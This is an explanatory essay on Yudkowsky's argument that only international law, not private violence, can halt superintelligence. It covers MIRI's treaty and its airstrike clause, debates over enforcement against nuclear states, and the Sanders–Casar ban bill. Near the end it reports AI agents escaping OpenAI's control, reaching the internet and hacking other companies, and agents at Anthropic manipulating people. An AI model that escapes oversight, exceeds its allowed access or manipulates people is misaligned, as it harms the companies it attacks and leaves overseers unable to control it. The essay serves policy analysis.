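After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* on 13 April 2026. Some opponents of AI regulation had argued that anyone who truly expected superintelligence to kill everyone should approve of such attacks. Yudkowsky replied that the attacks were futile and that the force he had proposed in TIME differed in kind.

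### Why a firebomb cannot enforce a ban

Yudkowsky accepts the libertarian point that all government rests on violence, but he thinks it matters whether people can predict and avoid that violence. In a well-run country, people know that they can pay their taxes and not get shot. Force comes from a few sources, such as the country, the state and the city, and almost anyone can learn their rules. The rules may be cruel, but even an oppressed peasant who has to hand over two-thirds of the harvest knows how to avoid something worse.

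Yudkowsky then argues that a ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere. If a product endangers only the customers who choose it, he would normally leave the matter to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws. But a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the planet, so only an international agreement would protect them.

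Yudkowsky argues that a private attacker cannot bring about such a halt. AI companies want more chips than NVIDIA can make, so if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its share. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided to close the laboratory, Google would replace him. Yudkowsky contrasts this with climate activism, where stopping one coal plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity. It would delay extinction by less than 5%, because the pace of research is not proportional to the number of researchers.

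By the same reasoning, a government that bombs a data center achieves only a limited amount if everyone else can keep buying chips and training. Yudkowsky says the sentence in TIME was about protecting a ban that was already working. Hendrycks and his co-authors, by contrast, expect rivals to sabotage each other's projects with no ban in place. On Yudkowsky's argument, such sabotage would mostly delay superintelligence.

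He also argues that violence harms the cause, because movements that give up their morals lose the sympathy of the public and politicians. He says statistics show that nonviolent movements succeed more often, particularly in states with functioning police. Several commenters disputed this. One pointed out that former members of the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings, later obtained sought-after university posts. Another, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80% confident that violent protests do not work but only 40% confident that they backfire.

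That review included a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Stories about nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Stories about violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. This is better evidence that violence fails to help a cause than that it harms one, and the experiments measured readers' reactions, not changes in the law.

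One commenter was uneasy that the essay relied so heavily on the futility of violence, because that leaves open what a person should do if violence would work. Yudkowsky had already rejected the idea that violence would be justified if it worked in a Twitter post, which linked to his older essay on why good ends do not justify harmful means among humans.

### The airstrike sentence, three years later

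TIME gave Yudkowsky one day to write the 2023 article, but he says he chose the words about an airstrike carefully. He included them because many treaties exist only on paper, and the one he proposed would have to be enforced. Also, if he had left enforcement out, critics would have said he had not realised that somebody might need to use force.

He also repeats his 2023 argument that wars often start because a government fails to predict how others will respond, adding examples. By one account he cites, Britain warned Germany in 1939 that it would defend Poland, but Hitler read the messages himself and took their diplomatic phrasing as conciliatory. Yudkowsky thinks Saddam Hussein may have similarly misread American diplomats before invading Kuwait in 1990.

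A commenter disputed the first example, saying that Hitler did consult his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself that the British were bluffing. Ribbentrop had the German embassy in London send Hitler translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement. If that is right, plainer wording might not have helped much, because even a clear threat can fail if the people around a leader tell him that nobody will carry it out.

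Yudkowsky complains that opponents invented quotations in which he called for "nuking datacenters". He says that a conventional missile would do, and that he regards the taboo against using nuclear weapons first as one of the great achievements since the Second World War. However, a commenter quoted a podcast from before the TIME article in which he imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. Another commenter supplied his later response, in which he said that he had forgotten the remark, had been speaking off the cuff about what a surviving world might look like, and now recanted and apologised. The restriction to conventional weapons, which he stated on 31 March 2023, therefore replaced a looser position.

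Yudkowsky's main example in 2026 is North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs. In his scenario, it steals chips and builds a data center that nobody can monitor. He thinks diplomats should tell North Korea sincerely that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries will destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. If diplomacy fails, he would have them carry out the strike. He does not expect North Korea to respond with nuclear weapons, because its leaders probably know how that would end for them. But he would not let fear of a nuclear response prevent the strike, because the project endangers everyone.

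The 2026 example is an easier case than the one Yudkowsky chose in 2023. His example then was Russia, a far larger nuclear power, and he said the allies should strike even if retaliation were certain. In 2026 he calls retaliation unlikely. He does not withdraw the earlier claim, and his reasoning would still support it, since extinction would be worse than any nuclear exchange. But a reader who first met the argument in the 2026 essay would think he accepts a smaller risk.

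The timing of the strike is as unclear as it was in the book. North Korea is to "shut down" its data center, which suggests a finished one, whereas the TIME article referred to a cluster under construction. Yudkowsky may have been thinking of a facility that intelligence agencies had missed until then.

### Can governments meet the same standard?

The objection that states are not always lawful came up immediately in the comments. One reader cited the English Civil War, arguing that Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament upheld rules the king was breaking, not because it was already part of the state. The reader added that governments can be capricious too, for instance when prosecutors choose whom to pursue. If so, whether violence is predictable or chaotic does not depend simply on whether a state carries it out.

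Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this. He writes that a "high-functioning ideal state" provides predictable force, and that not all actual countries do. This answer is reasonable for ordinary policing, where citizens of a decent country can compare his ideal with what they have. It helps less with a treaty, because actual countries would enforce it. Iran's government, for example, could not easily have worked out in 2026 which of the shifting American war aims it had to satisfy.

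Article XII partly meets Yudkowsky's standard. A government can look up the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling before it starts a training run, and an attacker has to announce what would end the attack. But any party may act alone on evidence it finds credible, so a country outside the agreement would have to guess how dozens of governments might each read the same satellite image. Yudkowsky objects to private violence partly because people cannot live with an unguessably long list of possible attackers, and under MIRI's own draft a non-party would still face a fairly long list.

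He also understates what the ban would require of ordinary people. For nearly everyone, he says, it adds only a rule against spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data center to build a superintelligence. MIRI's agreement goes much further, covering clusters of chips worth about half a million dollars and some research that needs no data center. A mathematician with an idea for a more efficient training method might struggle to predict whether publishing it would be a crime.

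### Would nuclear powers enforce it?

In a longer reply on LessWrong, one writer agreed with Yudkowsky that attacks on AI researchers are wrong and stupid, but argued that international law could not prevent extinction either. The writer first cited broken promises, starting with North Korea, which signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb anyway. Ukraine gave up its nuclear warheads in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia annexed part of Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest in 2022, and no foreign army came to Ukraine's defence.

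One commenter answered that North Korea, though highly motivated, took 21 years after signing the treaty to conduct its first nuclear test, so the treaty seems to have had some effect. Other governments sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons and supplies, even though none of them thought the war threatened humanity's existence.

Yudkowsky would agree that a treaty nobody enforces is worthless, so the dispute is about whether the enforcers would act. The reply's author sees a pattern in which governments make the largest possible threat, retreat part of the way and declare success. An AI treaty would need them to carry out threats against nuclear-armed states, perhaps more than once. The commenter mentioned the decades of sanctions on Iran, but conceded that a treaty between nuclear powers with reasons to cheat is a hard problem. The North Korea example is particularly hard because the plan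 works best if North Korea believes the warning, and its leaders would judge the warning partly by how the same governments had behaved before.

The incentives to cheat also differ from those of the Cold War. American and Soviet leaders both expected to lose a nuclear war, whereas a government that builds superintelligence first might expect to win outright and face no retaliation. According to the reply, everyone would probably lose, but leaders act on what they believe. Commenters on the reply thought that mass unemployment or a large accident could change those beliefs, but the one who mentioned an accident warned against counting on or hoping for one.

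Enriching uranium also takes specialised plants that give off heat, vibration and radiation, whereas a country such as Russia could spread a training run over tens of thousands of ordinary servers with general-purpose processors. Each would be much slower than a server with AI chips, but satellites could not distinguish them from other ordinary servers. The commenter doubted that this would work, because machines that train a model together have to exchange data quickly. The commenter also asked what share of the world's processors it would take, since using even 1% would make the project conspicuous.

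For now, the commenter probably has the stronger argument. Scher and Thiergart's case for slow links between groups of chips depends entirely on training needing a lot of communication between those groups. Developers are trying to reduce that need, so the chip controls will keep working only if MIRI's research ban does too.

Finally, the author argues that a flawed treaty could be worse than none. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons program, Biopreparat, until the early 1990s. The program employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western intelligence missed it for most of that time. An AI treaty might likewise stop the most cautious companies while dictatorships carried on. The author fears a superintelligence under a dictator's control even more than one that kills everybody.

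Biopreparat is a good warning about the limits of intelligence services but a weaker one about the limits of inspections, because the Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. MIRI's agreement does, although the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory.

The two sides also disagreed about how much time a leaky treaty would gain. The author put it at two years, while the commenter thought it would be at least a decade, given how far other countries lag behind. Scher and colleagues were closer to the author. They guessed that a pause by the United States and China, with nobody enforcing it elsewhere, would last a couple of years. So by MIRI's own estimate, most of the benefit of a halt depends on what happens to third countries, which the airstrikes are meant to deal with. The author proposed only a much larger search for an alternative.

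### MIRI's summary of its agreement

In May 2026, MIRI published an informal summary of the November agreement, whose full report is over fifty pages long. Unlike the November announcement, the summary mentions military force near the beginning. MIRI predicts that governments that understand the danger of superintelligence may attack foreign projects pre-emptively, whether or not a treaty exists. The agreement is meant to give them other options, such as inspections they can rely on without trusting each other, a way to settle disputes and an orderly way to withdraw. If those fail, MIRI writes, the agreement "acknowledges the right of states" to carry out narrow cyber and military operations.

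MIRI concludes that a treaty is necessary, while Hendrycks and his co-authors concluded from much the same prediction that it was not. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky told governments to fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, whereas MIRI presents the agreement as a way to avoid war. The two positions are compatible, since Yudkowsky always hoped that nobody would have to carry out the threat, but MIRI's is much easier for a foreign minister to repeat in public.

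Further down, in its article-by-article summary, MIRI uses a different verb, writing that Article XII "authorizes" signatories to act, as if the agreement itself gave them permission. The table compares Article XII with MIRI's summary of it.

| Point | Article XII | Summary of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for using force | Cites self-defence under the UN Charter, and also "authorizes" action | "Acknowledges the right" in the introduction, "authorizes" later |
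| Steps before force | Other approaches first, with no set number, except in emergencies or when time is short | "Exhausting the alternatives", except in emergencies |
| Targets | AI hardware and facilities that directly enable AI development | "Facilities developing ASI" |
| Harm to civilians | Minimised where practical, subject to the needs of the mission | Minimised |
| Conquest and regime change | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
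| States that have left | Still exposed to force | Not mentioned |
| Review afterwards | By the Executive Council | The same |

Most of these simplifications make Article XII look more restrained than it is. The summary does not mention that the needs of the mission can override the protection of civilians, or that force remains possible against a country that has withdrawn. But MIRI also left out the ban on conquest, one of the article's best features, so it seems more likely that MIRI was just shortening the article than deliberately making it sound gentle.

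Replacing "authorising" with "acknowledging" changes only the presentation. Article XII already contained both ideas in September 2025, and an informal summary cannot amend it. A government that joined would have the same powers under either description. The wording could still affect whether governments join, because a legislature may find it easier to recognise an existing right than to license new attacks. But legislators would be mistaken to rely on an existing right. If the right of self-defence does not extend to an unfinished AI model, as many international lawyers would say, there is no right to acknowledge and the agreement itself has to grant permission.

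In the first stage of MIRI's suggested path, the United States and China promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This creates a small problem, because some of the least violent ways to stop a training run, such as an AI-assisted attack on a data center's power supply, might break that promise. The two governments would presumably want an exception, but the country under attack would presumably not recognise it.

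### Bans in Congress, and the question of action abroad

Yudkowsky recalls being asked about a plan by politicians to stop building data centers in the United States until there were sensible regulations. He answered that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data center in another country. The politicians later added a rule against exporting GPUs to countries without similar regulations, and he was amazed to think that he might have had some influence. He does not name the bill, but his description fits Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would halt new data centers until Congress passes protections against the dangers of AI.

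Sanders went further in September. His office announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence permanently, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They introduced it on 23 September, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. One of the bill's two definitions of superintelligence, a system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, is very close to the one in MIRI's September draft. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, ten times MIRI's ceiling, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a British bill also seeks a ban.

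In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose US penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

For other countries, the sponsors list international agreements, coordination with allies, and policies such as export controls. Their summary does not mention sabotage or military strikes. The bill's methods abroad are close to the first steps in MIRI's plan, but leave out the last one. The United States would keep its existing military powers, but the sponsors do not ask it to announce that it would use them. Such an announcement is a large part of what Yudkowsky proposes.

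Domestically, the bill relies on the kind of force Yudkowsky defends, exercised by courts and police under a published law. It is less clear whether people could predict when that force would be used. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would prohibit any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which it describes as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors had said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so on their own description the leading companies would already be breaking the law. The penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

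A test based on traits is harder to apply before training than MIRI's FLOP limits, but it covers dangerous systems no matter how little computing power was used to train them. In November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and hoped some Republicans would support it.

Events over the summer had given legislators a reason to consider dangers in their own country. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since their book came out, describes AI agents that broke loose within OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. It also mentions a similar incident at Anthropic in which agents manipulated people. Both companies are American, and no rogue state was involved. If the United States had already joined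 a ban, its own regulators and police could have closed those projects. Airstrikes would matter only for countries where nobody was willing to close such projects.
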